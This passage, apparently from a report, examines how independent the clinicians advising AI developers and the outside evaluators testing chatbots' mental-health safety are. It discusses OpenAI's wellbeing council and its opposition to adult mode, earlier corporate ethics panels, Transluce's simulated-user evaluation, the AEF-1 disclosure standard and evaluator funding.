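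Bak-Coleman and colleagues also looked for ties among editors and reviewers. Of 80 academic editors, 34% had ties, and none of the published papers disclosed those ties. About 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named had recent ties.

An estimated 80% of the 295 papers had an industry tie through an author, editor or reviewer. For 194 of them (66%), the tie was a known one through an author or editor. For the other 101, the team assumed two anonymous reviewers per paper and used data on named reviewers to estimate how often at least one would have a tie. For example, if each reviewer had a 30% chance of a tie, the chance for a pair would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. That would add about 52 papers and bring the total to 83%. The team's model gave 79.9%, with a plausible range of 74% to 85%. The named reviewers volunteered, so they may not be typical, but the total would still be 66% even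 if no anonymous reviewer had a tie.

A bigger weakness is that "tie" is defined so broadly. The most common kind was past collaboration. A paper counts towards the 80% if one reviewer wrote an article with a Microsoft researcher three years earlier, even if the article had nothing to do with social media and no money changed hands. Few people would consider that equivalent to a salary. The figure measures how often papers have any contact with the industry, so it can't show how many conclusions the industry changed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also kept their data private because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't recheck each case.

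Other weaknesses make the figures too low. Public records do not show most consulting, shares, board seats or unrestricted gifts. The team checked editors' CVs and found that public sources had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. The papers came from a few famous journals, and less prominent journals may differ.

The team also sorted the papers by subject. Papers with industry ties were over-represented in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms work. That would fit a company's interest in drawing attention to users instead of its product, though the study cannot show whether money caused the pattern. In mental health, the share of papers with ties was close to the roughly half expected from the sample as a whole. This is evidence against the idea that companies have concentrated on mental-health research in particular,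 but it doesn't show that the research is independent. It also doesn't show whether, within mental health, researchers with ties tend to study teenagers' habits while the others study what the platform shows them.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclosed their interests in unusual detail. For example, two of them had attended a conference at which Google paid for accommodation, and their research centre had received money and computing credits from Microsoft. Those details are much more useful to readers than "the authors declare no competing interests".

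### What AI developers disclose about their clinicians

OpenAI has published more than most developers about its mental-health advisers. The table lists what it has announced about its council, physician network and grants, alongside what an outsider would still need to know.

| Item | What OpenAI has announced | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Council members and a few employees | Most of the 260 or more mental-health experts; why council members leave |
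| Pay | The size of its research grants | Whether council members receive a fee; what raters earn |
| Shares | Nothing about the council | Whether members hold shares, options or a promise of either |
| Confidentiality | Nothing about the council | What members may say in public, including after they leave |
| Advice given | Help with choosing parental controls and wording alerts to parents; the network's general tasks | Written recommendations, with dates |
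| Advice refused | No example from the council | How many recommendations the company refused, and why |

At other companies, outsiders depend largely on what the experts declare about themselves, and the guideline authors show how often experts leave things out.

Publishing advisers' names helps, but nobody can test whether better-paid advisers hold milder opinions if their fees are secret. Readers also can't tell whether an adviser who never criticises ChatGPT is satisfied with it or has signed an agreement to keep quiet.

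### A statement for one council member

An adequate statement would give amounts, explain what the member may say and report what happened to the advice. Here is one for an invented psychiatrist, with invented figures:

> Dr Elena Ruiz, a child psychiatrist, joined the council on 1 March 2026 for two years. The company's head of safety chose her, and either side can end the appointment with 30 days' notice. The company pays her $24,000 a year and spent $3,100 on her travel in 2026. She holds no shares or options in the company. It has given her university laboratory a research grant of $90,000 and access to conversation records until June 2027. She also advises a competing developer for $10,000 a year. Nobody in her household works for an AI company. She may not reveal unreleased products or users' personal information, but she may criticise the company in public, describe her advice on any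 released product and explain her reasons if she resigns. In 2026 she attended nine of ten meetings and worked about 60 hours. She saw summaries of safety tests for two models before release, but not the conversations behind them. She did not approve either release, and the company did not ask her to. She made 14 written recommendations. The company adopted eight, adopted two in part, refused three and has not decided on one. It refused her advice to end long conversations with users who show signs of mania, because it expected too many false alarms, and she still disagrees with that decision. Dr Ruiz and the company both confirmed this statement on 1 December 2026. The statement will stay online for five years after she leaves.

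For Dr Ruiz, access to the conversation records may matter more than the fee. The sentence about the two releases prevents the company from using her name to suggest that she judged the models safe. Keeping the statement online after she leaves would prevent her from disappearing from the page without notice, as two members of OpenAI's council did.

The company's lawyers would probably object most to the paragraph on refused advice, because it could be used in court. They might tell advisers to put less in writing. Publishing the number of refusals every year and the details after a delay would reduce but not remove that risk.

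Some advisers would object to publishing their fees, especially if they have faced harassment. Publishing ranges instead of exact amounts would protect their privacy a little and still let readers distinguish $2,000 from $200,000.

The number of recommendations could also mislead people. A company could adopt thirteen suggestions about wording and refuse the only one that would have reduced its number of users, so the statement needs to describe the refused advice as well as count it.

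## When advice changes a product and when it is overruled

The company in Dr Ruiz's statement adopted eight of her 14 recommendations in full. Her influence depends on what the company would have done without her advice, not on how often it consulted her. If its engineers had already planned six of the eight changes, her advice accounted for only two.

An adviser can influence a product without saying anything, if a product manager drops an idea because the advisory council would obviously object to it. Outsiders will probably never hear about that idea.

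Nobody can see what the company would have done without the advice, so claims about influence are usually claims about probability. If a council's objection raises the chance of a delay from 40% to 60%, it has influenced the company. But a journalist who sees only the delay can't tell whether it would have happened anyway.

### From being informed to being able to block

Advisers' formal powers are easier to observe than their influence. They run roughly from the weakest to the strongest like this:

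| Level | What the adviser can do | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn of a plan or decision | Tell the adviser, perhaps after deciding |
| Consulted | Give an opinion before the decision | Hear it |
| Answered in writing | Make a recommendation and get a reply | Accept it or give reasons for refusing |
| Able to escalate | Take a dispute over the product team's head | Have a senior executive or the board consider it |
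| Able to delay | Hold up a launch for a set time or until a test is finished | Wait |
| Able to block | Withhold approval | Change the plan or drop it |

The last three levels are decision rights, which some committees in medicine already have. OpenAI has described its wellbeing council as a body that advises and asks questions, which puts it at the second level.

A psychologist whom the head of product trusts may change a product more than one who has a veto but is afraid to use it. Formal power matters most when the company would have to give up a lot to follow the advice, because companies often follow easier advice out of goodwill. The same council can also have different levels of influence over different decisions, as OpenAI's seems to have had.

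### OpenAI's adult mode

On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced its council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults in December. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. His argument had some force, because adults can legally read erotic novels, and a company that refuses to write one is making that choice for them. When people criticised the plan, Altman answered that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He also suggested that erotica would help growth and revenue, according to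 the Journal.

OpenAI soon postponed the launch to early 2026 while it worked on software that estimates a user's age. The company was testing in several countries whether the software could identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. On 20 January, OpenAI announced a wider rollout of the software in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), saying it would protect teenagers and let the company treat adults like adults.

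That same month OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode, and every member opposed it. Their main objections were that erotic conversation could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in an unhealthy way, and that minors would find a way to access it. One member said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", and mentioned users who had killed themselves after becoming intensely attached to the chatbot.

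The Decoder writes that the members voted at the meeting, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes only a unanimous warning. A vote would suggest a more formal procedure, but OpenAI did not have to follow either a vote or a warning. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI had already told the members it would go ahead despite their concerns. If so, it was informing them of a decision and letting them object.

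The members' first reason was a plausible clinical judgement, but hardly anyone had studied how erotic chatbots affect people over time. The second was easier to check. The Journal reported that OpenAI's software had at one stage misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT every week, about 12 million could have got past this check. Fewer would have been harmed, because many of them would never have asked for erotica.

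OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but a standard that is good enough for choosing how to answer a homework question, where little is lost if the software mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, can be too low for other purposes. The company could also have caught more minors by setting the software to flag more users as possibly underage, though more adults would then have had to prove their age.

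Some employees shared the council's concerns, warning of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and erotic chats replacing real relationships. Separately, the engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content. When they used training data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI's plan to allow only text at first would have avoided explicit images but not written scenes of this kind.

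### The executive who objected

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, also opposed adult mode. Her team wrote the rules and safeguards for how people may use OpenAI's products. She told colleagues that the company's protections against child-exploitation material and its measures to keep adult content from teenagers were too weak.

OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January, after a leave of absence. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". She called the allegation "absolutely false". Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, calls the episode "shady" and suggests that OpenAI punished her for objecting. He points to a mentoring programme for women that she had started at the company, but the programme is not evidence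 for or against the allegation.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. The order of events fits retaliation and a disciplinary case that happened to involve a critic equally well. Colleagues considering objecting to a launch could not know which it was either, and some may have become more cautious about speaking up. A company can reduce this problem by having someone outside the management chain review the dismissal of any employee who has recently raised a safety concern.

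### Why OpenAI shelved it

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes the spokesperson as saying that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotica.

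The council got the result it wanted, but the timing makes it hard to give it most of the credit. OpenAI had already delayed the launch once before the January briefing, and it continued the project for weeks afterwards.

The age checks explain the first delay well but the final decision less well, since OpenAI was defending the software's error rate as normal for the industry. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the rate was still above 10% when OpenAI shelved the feature.

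Business priorities probably mattered more. In the same week, OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, which had nothing to do with erotic chat. TechSpot reported that the company was turning towards products for companies and away from what it called "side quests". Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". xAI, a competitor, had just got into serious trouble over sexual images that its Grok chatbot made of real people, including children. The Next Web's own interpretation is that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

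But OpenAI also gave a reason that sounds much like the council's. It said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". The company may have taken this reason from its employees, one of whom, a senior staff member, left over the issue, or it may have been describing a commercial decision in more respectable terms.

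The Journal had also published the council's warning between the March postponement and the decision to shelve the feature, and an investor in a company facing wrongful-death suits would remember the phrase "sexy suicide coach." Most likely, adult mode had become expensive and unprofitable, and the warning made it look worse. If so, the council members influenced OpenAI more through the Journal's coverage than through their meeting with the company.

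Better evidence may come later. If OpenAI revives adult mode as soon as its age checks improve, without waiting for the research, that will show that the council's worry about dependence had little influence.

### Advice that OpenAI used

OpenAI credits its advisers with some changes to ChatGPT. The clearest case is the parental controls of September 2025, where OpenAI took advice on which to build first and how to word the alerts to parents.

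These differences matter because an accusing message might lead a parent to confront a frightened child, and an earlier release can help families three months sooner. But OpenAI had already decided to offer parental controls, so the advice changed only their order and tone. In February 2026 OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no numbers. Good design advice also doesn't guarantee that the product will work. In October, Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had found that protections in OpenAI's version for teenagers did not work as promised.

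OpenAI launched a more ambitious feature, trusted contact, on 7 May 2026. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact. Trained reviewers read the exchange, within an hour if possible. If they share the concern, OpenAI tells the contact in a short message that suicide came up and asks them to check in, but doesn't share a transcript.

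A clinician could recognise much of this design. It draws on research showing that social connection protects people against suicide, warns the user first, and doesn't require a friend to act as a therapist. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) credits the council, the physician network and the American Psychological Association, among others, but doesn't explain who contributed what. An outsider therefore can't tell whether clinicians proposed the feature, shaped it or approved a nearly finished version.

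Chatterjee (2026) reported in September, in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, that setting up trusted contacts could be hard for someone in crisis. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, people set the feature up through the settings menu, and it isn't available on accounts that companies and universities provide.

In a calculation with invented figures, offering the feature at sign-up instead of in a menu increases the number of messages far more than improving the software does. Suppose 1,000 people in serious danger use ChatGPT, and 2% of them have a contact who has accepted. If the software notices 70% of these cases and the reviewers confirm 90% of those, about 13 contacts get a message (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.9). If the software noticed 90%, about 16 would. If OpenAI instead offered the feature to everyone when they opened an account, and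 20% set it up, 126 contacts would get a message with the original software.

OpenAI might not want to ask about suicide whenever someone opens an account, and some users would find the question intrusive. Still, clinicians who gave excellent advice on the wording of the alert could have much less effect than whoever decided where to put the setting.

### Four earlier panels

Other technology companies had outside panels well before OpenAI did, and four of them have already ended.

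**DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers (2016–2018).** DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, had obtained the records of about 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free, a hospital trust, for an app called Streams that warns doctors of kidney injury. It appointed a panel to scrutinise its health work. The reviewers couldn't stop a project, but they had a budget to commission their own investigations, including a security audit, and published annual reports.

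In July 2017 Britain's data-protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law in the way it shared the records. Journalists, not the panel, had exposed the arrangement the year before. In its more prescient second report, in June 2018, the panel warned that DeepMind could gain excessive monopoly power and asked it to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google's parent company. Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It disbanded the panel, saying that a body set up for a British company was unlikely to suit a global one.

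Google announced an AI ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition, but they had no power over any product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Under pressure from employees, Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met.

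**Axon's ethics board (2018–2022).** Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. In 2019 its board recommended that the company not put face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. Axon wasn't selling such a product at the time, so the advice was fairly easy to follow. But in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

In 2022 Axon consulted the board on a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the members voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that Axon would develop such drones to stop school shootings, a much larger project than the trial the board had advised against. Members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Within days Smith had paused the project, and nine of the twelve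 members had resigned over the dispute. Smith said that he had wanted to start a public debate, but Axon already had the board to debate such ideas.

**Twitter's Trust and Safety Council (2016–2022)** was a much larger and looser body of about 100 organisations and individuals who volunteered advice on harassment, child exploitation, suicide prevention and other subjects. They could not overrule anyone. In 2019 some members complained to the company that it was ignoring them. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on 8 December three members resigned, saying users' safety was getting worse. Four days later the company dissolved the council by email, shortly before a scheduled meeting.

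### What gave the panels leverage

A change of owner or a reorganisation could end any of these panels, however good their advice was. But while they lasted, some had much more leverage than others.

DeepMind's reviewers got most of their influence from publishing their concerns. In June 2018 they said publicly that they were worried about Google's parent company, which made it harder to present the move announced that November as routine. They did not stop the move, but critics could cite what they had published. OpenAI's council has not published its objection to adult mode, which the public knows about only because somebody told a reporter.

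A panel also needs to hear about a plan early. Axon's board could vote on armed drones because the company had told it about the police trial. Because of that vote, Smith's announcement looked like a decision to ignore advice rather than a failure to ask for it. OpenAI similarly briefed its council before the launch.

The effect of resigning depends on how many members leave and whether they are free to explain why. Nine of the twelve members of Axon's advisory board resigned, which left the company without a working board. Only three of about 100 members resigned from Twitter's council, and Twitter could easily have continued with the rest if it had wanted to. Members can also use the threat of resignation only once, and a company that wants to be rid of its critics may not mind if they leave. Two names have disappeared from OpenAI's council page, but no public evidence connects this with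 adult mode.

A duty to answer advisers in writing would restrict a company less than giving them a veto. In January 2026, it would have required OpenAI to explain why it planned to proceed against unanimous advice and to state what error rate it would accept in its age checks. Executives might have answered evasively, but even an evasive answer would be useful evidence if the feature later went wrong, and someone who had to sign it might think harder about the question.

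### Whether a powerless council does harm

Some critics think a council without power is worse than none. They argue that its well-known members make a product seem safer than it is, so people trust it too much and legislators feel less need to act. This is commonly called ethics washing.

The argument can be right even if the advice improves the product. Suppose a council's suggestions reduce the rate of harmful answers by 5%, but its reputation increases the number of vulnerable people who confide in the chatbot by 10%. The total number of harmful answers rises by about 4.5% (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). If the reputation attracts only 2% more people, the total falls by about 3%. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for a real council. Researchers could begin by describing the same chatbot to two groups, mentioning an expert council to only one, and asking both how much they would trust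 the chatbot to help a suicidal friend.

OpenAI's record contains one good piece of evidence for the critics. When the company launched trusted contact, its announcement included praise from Munmun De Choudhury, a council member, and Arthur Evans of the American Psychological Association. Their praise may have been sincere, but the public learned through a leak that the same council had unanimously opposed adult mode. A parent who read only the company's own pages would have seen the praise without learning of the opposition.

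The adult-mode case also counts against the critics, because a company that appoints respected experts gives them the standing to embarrass it. If OpenAI had never formed a council, reporters could still have quoted worried psychiatrists, but unanimous opposition from its own advisers is much more damaging. Axon was embarrassed in the same way when its board resigned.

A veto would help a council stop a bad decision, but a council can avoid lending false credibility without one. DeepMind's reviewers had no veto, and readers of their second report are unlikely to have concluded that everything was fine. The greater danger is that a company can publish a council's approval while keeping the council's objections private. An expert considering a seat could therefore accept having no vote but insist on the right to publish a dissent.

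## Independent testing with the developer's cooperation

A clinician who wants the right to publish can also work with an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models but doesn't build them. The evaluator chooses its own clinicians, and together they decide what counts as a bad answer. If a psychologist there finds that a chatbot handles mania badly, the developer can keep the finding private only if the evaluator has signed a contract that allows it.

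An evaluator may have to sign such an agreement because it needs data and access that only the developer can provide. Anyone can send test messages to ChatGPT, but only OpenAI has the records of how people in distress write to the chatbot, and only OpenAI can let an outsider test a model before release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing their access or facing legal threats. So even when the developer no longer pays the psychologist, the evaluator still needs the developer's cooperation to run realistic tests.

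### Where realistic conversations come from

Test messages that a researcher invents may be too neat. A real user might complain about work, ask for help with a letter to a sister and never mention suicide.

Some researchers get real conversations from the users themselves. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test called DelusionEval from the transcripts of people who had reported psychological harm. In the test, a new model has to reply partway through one of these conversations. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*, Moore's research has relied partly on the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that collects chat logs from people who have had some kind of AI-related psychosis. For two of the studies, Moore and others analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people.

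A developer can't cut off an evaluator's access to these donated transcripts. But people donate them because something went wrong, so evaluators can't use them to measure how often a chatbot helps someone in a similar state. For that, they need the developer's records, or at least a good description of them.

### Transluce's simulated users

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, got such a description from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 31 August 2026 it published an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The work had four main steps:

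1. Transluce defined 14 behaviours to look for, with a working group of more than 30 clinical experts. They came from Harvard Medical School, Stanford, the support service Crisis Text Line and the American Psychological Association (also OpenAI's partner), among others.
2. It created 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases.
3. It had them talk to 77 variants of models that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026.
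4. Automated judges scored the conversations for the 14 behaviours.

This produced more than 50,000 conversations and more than a million messages, or about 20 per conversation. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each simulated user talked to each variant about four times (157 × 77 = 12,089 pairs). The method lets researchers test every model with the same simulated users without endangering anyone.

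Clinicians understand well how seven of the behaviours affect people in crisis. Transluce identified the other seven during the project, and these are more exploratory. One of them is helping with creative writing about suicide when the details suggest that the user is the main character. A high score for that behaviour is harder to interpret, because novelists also write about suicide.

Transluce checked its simulated users and judges with human labelling, automated diagnostics and data about real use. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make the simulated users sound more like real people.

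This protects users' privacy, but Transluce has to rely on the companies' searches. If a search missed people who only hint at suicide, the simulated users would hint less often than real people do, and the models would seem better at noticing distress than they are. Transluce could not read the chats to check for this mistake.

The length of the test conversations is another limit. A model that avoids reinforcing a delusion for 20 messages may start reinforcing it after several weeks. The people whose logs Moore studied had each contributed about 20,000 messages.

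Transluce has published the transcripts, the descriptions of its simulated users, the scoring criteria and more than a million of the judges' results. A hospital team that thinks a judge was too lenient can rescore the same conversations. But as with any public test, developers can also train their models on the material. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, keeps some of its tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on the private and shared tasks.

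### What the test found

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Recent models connected people with human support much more often, and Transluce found almost no cases in which they endorsed or facilitated suicide.

This is strong evidence of improvement, because old and new models talked with the same simulated users. The new models also differ widely, and the one with the highest rate still reinforced delusions or mania in more than a third of conversations. Transluce chose many of its simulated users to be difficult, though, so these percentages should not be applied to all chatbot users.

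Even a test of this size can miss a rare failure. Each variant had about 650 conversations on average. If all of them had concerned suicide and a model had never encouraged it, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.46%, a rough 95% upper limit found by dividing 3 by the number of conversations. NPR roughly estimates that 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.46% of them would be about 6,200 people. The real number may be far lower, but a test can't show that it is zero.

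Most of the remaining problems occurred when models treated a person's crisis as a task, for example by helping to write a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that". Models also increasingly combined good and bad behaviour in one reply, urging the user to seek support and then supplying the note. Scoring the behaviours separately was sensible because a judge that only looked for a crisis line would have passed such a reply.

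OpenAI told Axios that the report showed "encouraging progress", and Anthropic said that such reports help it see where its safeguards work and where they can improve. Neither response commits the company to fixing anything by a particular date.

### The app and the developer interface

Most evaluators test a model through its API, which lets other programs send it messages directly. Ordinary users talk to an app, where the developer can add instructions, filters and notices. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, point out that researchers almost never test models through the chat apps, although that is where people have these conversations.

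OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare how their models behave in the apps and through the API. The apps displayed banners offering sources of help, but the models were otherwise not generally safer there. Developers therefore can't assume that an app's other safeguards will make up for a model's bad answers. The finding also suggests that researchers without special access can use API tests as a reasonable guide to what users of these apps experience.

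Transluce could not make this comparison for the older models because they are no longer available in their developers' apps. GPT-4o may have behaved better or worse with real users in 2025 than it did in the test. Lawyers in the cases against OpenAI should therefore be cautious about using the model's score as evidence of what a particular person saw.

Researchers can run small comparisons without a developer's help. In February and March 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave five widely used models 30 suicide-related prompts to test whether safe behaviour came from the model or from safeguards in the app. Typing prompts into an app by hand is practical for a test of this size, but not for one with tens of thousands of long conversations.

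### The contract behind the access

Transluce published a template of the agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so outsiders know more about those agreements than about OpenAI's contracts with its own advisers. Readers can't tell from a template whether one company negotiated an exception, but other evaluators can use it to ask for the same terms.

A contract can limit an evaluator's independence through payment, the company's right to review or remove material, and its control over publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that company control over the evaluator's notes and records could undermine an assessment or make it less credible. Suppose a psychologist writes down that a model missed six of ten veiled references to suicide. If the company can keep the notes, the psychologist may be unable to prove the failures.

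A company can have good reason to review a report before publication, since the report may contain trade secrets or users' information. The difficult cases involve facts that are both confidential and important. For example, if a company's software alerts a human reviewer only when it estimates the risk of suicide at over 90%, the company could call that threshold a trade secret, but a clinician would want to publish it because it determines which users get help.

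### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce also published a disclosure under AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, issued the standard on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, so it was reporting under rules it had helped to write. That is common when a profession sets its first standards, but it makes outside criticism of the rules more important.

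SecureBio, another member, has explained how it applies each part of AEF-1:

| Part of the standard | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests versions close to the released product, asks for versions without safety filters, and reports when its access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | Accepts money to cover its costs or none at all, never makes funding depend on results, and gives developers no control over its work |
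| Freedom of analysis | Chooses the methods and writes the conclusions; developers see the report early and may identify confidential business information |
| Methods and results | Publishes which tests it ran, with which settings, and the results |
| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous or legally protected material, but developers may not remove unfavourable findings; indicates whether any removal affects the conclusions |

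Most of these practices would suit mental-health testing. For example, a psychologist could test a version without filters to see whether the model itself answers a suicidal user well or whether a filter has been catching its mistakes.

The clauses on conflicts of interest have drawn the sharpest criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026) goes through them one at a time in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He also led the research on undisclosed industry ties in papers about social media.

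**Control by the developer (section 2.2).** The company under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that a competitor still could, although section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shares in it. He gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested in 2025. The investment doesn't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a competitor may want a harsh verdict, which is also a conflict of interest. American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing product discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations.

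Under section 2.4, evaluators must state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. The question doesn't cover a job that ended last month, past consulting or a job offer. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman reports that an evaluator at METR, which tests advanced AI models, was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, and that METR still correctly answered "No" to the question. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required.

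Another of his examples concerns Transluce's evaluation, which included GPT-4o. Luke Hewitt, one of its co-authors, had previously consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to OpenAI's published report on GPT-4o's safety. The tie is relevant, and asking about recent work would have revealed it. There is no sign that it made the evaluation lenient, since GPT-4o did far worse than the newer models.

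Bak-Coleman concludes that the AEF-1 standard gives an appearance of independence to evaluations that companies have clearly captured. His examples support the weaker claim that evaluators can follow the standard and still have ties that a medical journal would ask about. They don't show that anyone changed a result.

His most important objection, and perhaps the hardest to address, is that an evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason not to anger the developer, even if it receives no money and controls its own report. Disclosure doesn't remove that incentive. The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the evaluator knows that others want the same access.

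In September 2026, before Bak-Coleman published these objections, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed stricter terms for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer while employed by another organisation. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. This independence must extend to competitors of the company under test. The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluators and let them disagree publicly, which would make it harder for a company to rely on the mildest evaluator.

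### Who pays for evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations in 75 of the developers' system cards. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 from outsiders, or slightly more than two per card. The same few organisations appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of the evaluators that helped test their models.

Philanthropic, corporate and government money for outside evaluation was also more concentrated than chance would explain. The mapping could include only disclosed funding, and developers choose which evaluations to cite in their system cards, so a critical test that a developer never mentioned would not appear. The mapping also counts a short automated check and a large clinical study equally, so it can't show which evaluations most influenced a release.

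To limit its dependence on developers, the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI promises in *We are committed to transparency* to take no more than 10% of its annual revenue from for-profit AI developers or charities acting for them. It usually charges them market rates, because free work would have donors subsidising the companies.

The cap reduces the harm to an evaluator when a client leaves. Losing a developer that provides 10% of its revenue may force an evaluator to cancel a project, while losing one that provides 60% may force it to close. The cap also makes large paid studies difficult. To accept $400,000 from developers, an organisation with this rule needs total revenue of at least $4 million, including at least $3.6 million from other sources.

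Much of that money is likely to come from foundations, which can have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes a small group of evaluators with overlapping staff and funding from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Shared donors could lead several evaluators to study the same risks and neglect others, such as emotional dependence, though they don't give OpenAI control over a report.

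FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish findings that contain no confidential information, and has refused contracts that would have restricted this right. But it signs confidentiality agreements and often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models, though it won't give up its freedom to comment on public ones. A psychologist working under such terms might find a dangerous flaw before release and be unable to warn anyone outside the company until the model was public.

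Two recent proposals would have someone other than the developer pay the evaluator directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund that leading companies would pay into, starting with help from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an institution to accredit and fund evaluators. Companies, or vendors they select, do much of the testing before release, but the proposal goes too far in describing AI safety claims as relying "entirely" on such tests, since university teams already test public models on their own.

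### An evaluator with something to sell

An outside organization can have a commercial interest even if no AI developer pays it. A team from Spring Health, which sells mental-health services mostly through employers, created VERA-MH, an automated test of how safely chatbots handle suicide risk (Bentley, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

Practising clinicians and academic experts based the VERA-MH rubric on established practice in managing suicide risk. One AI model plays users with different levels of risk, another scores the chatbot's replies, and the team has compared those scores with clinicians' ratings. The design resembles Transluce's, but VERA-MH focuses on suicide.

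Spring Health's clinicians see patients at risk of suicide, so they have experience that many AI researchers lack. But the company could benefit if employers decided that general chatbots were unsafe and bought its services instead. It could also benefit from a test that its own AI products passed easily. For instance, a rubric might give a high weight to referrals to professional care. Many suicide specialists would support that choice, but it would also help a company that sells that care.

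None of this shows that the rubric is biased. VERA-MH is open source, so another clinical team can change the weights and see whether the chatbots rank differently. If the ranking hardly changes, Spring Health's commercial interest matters much less.

### What governments require

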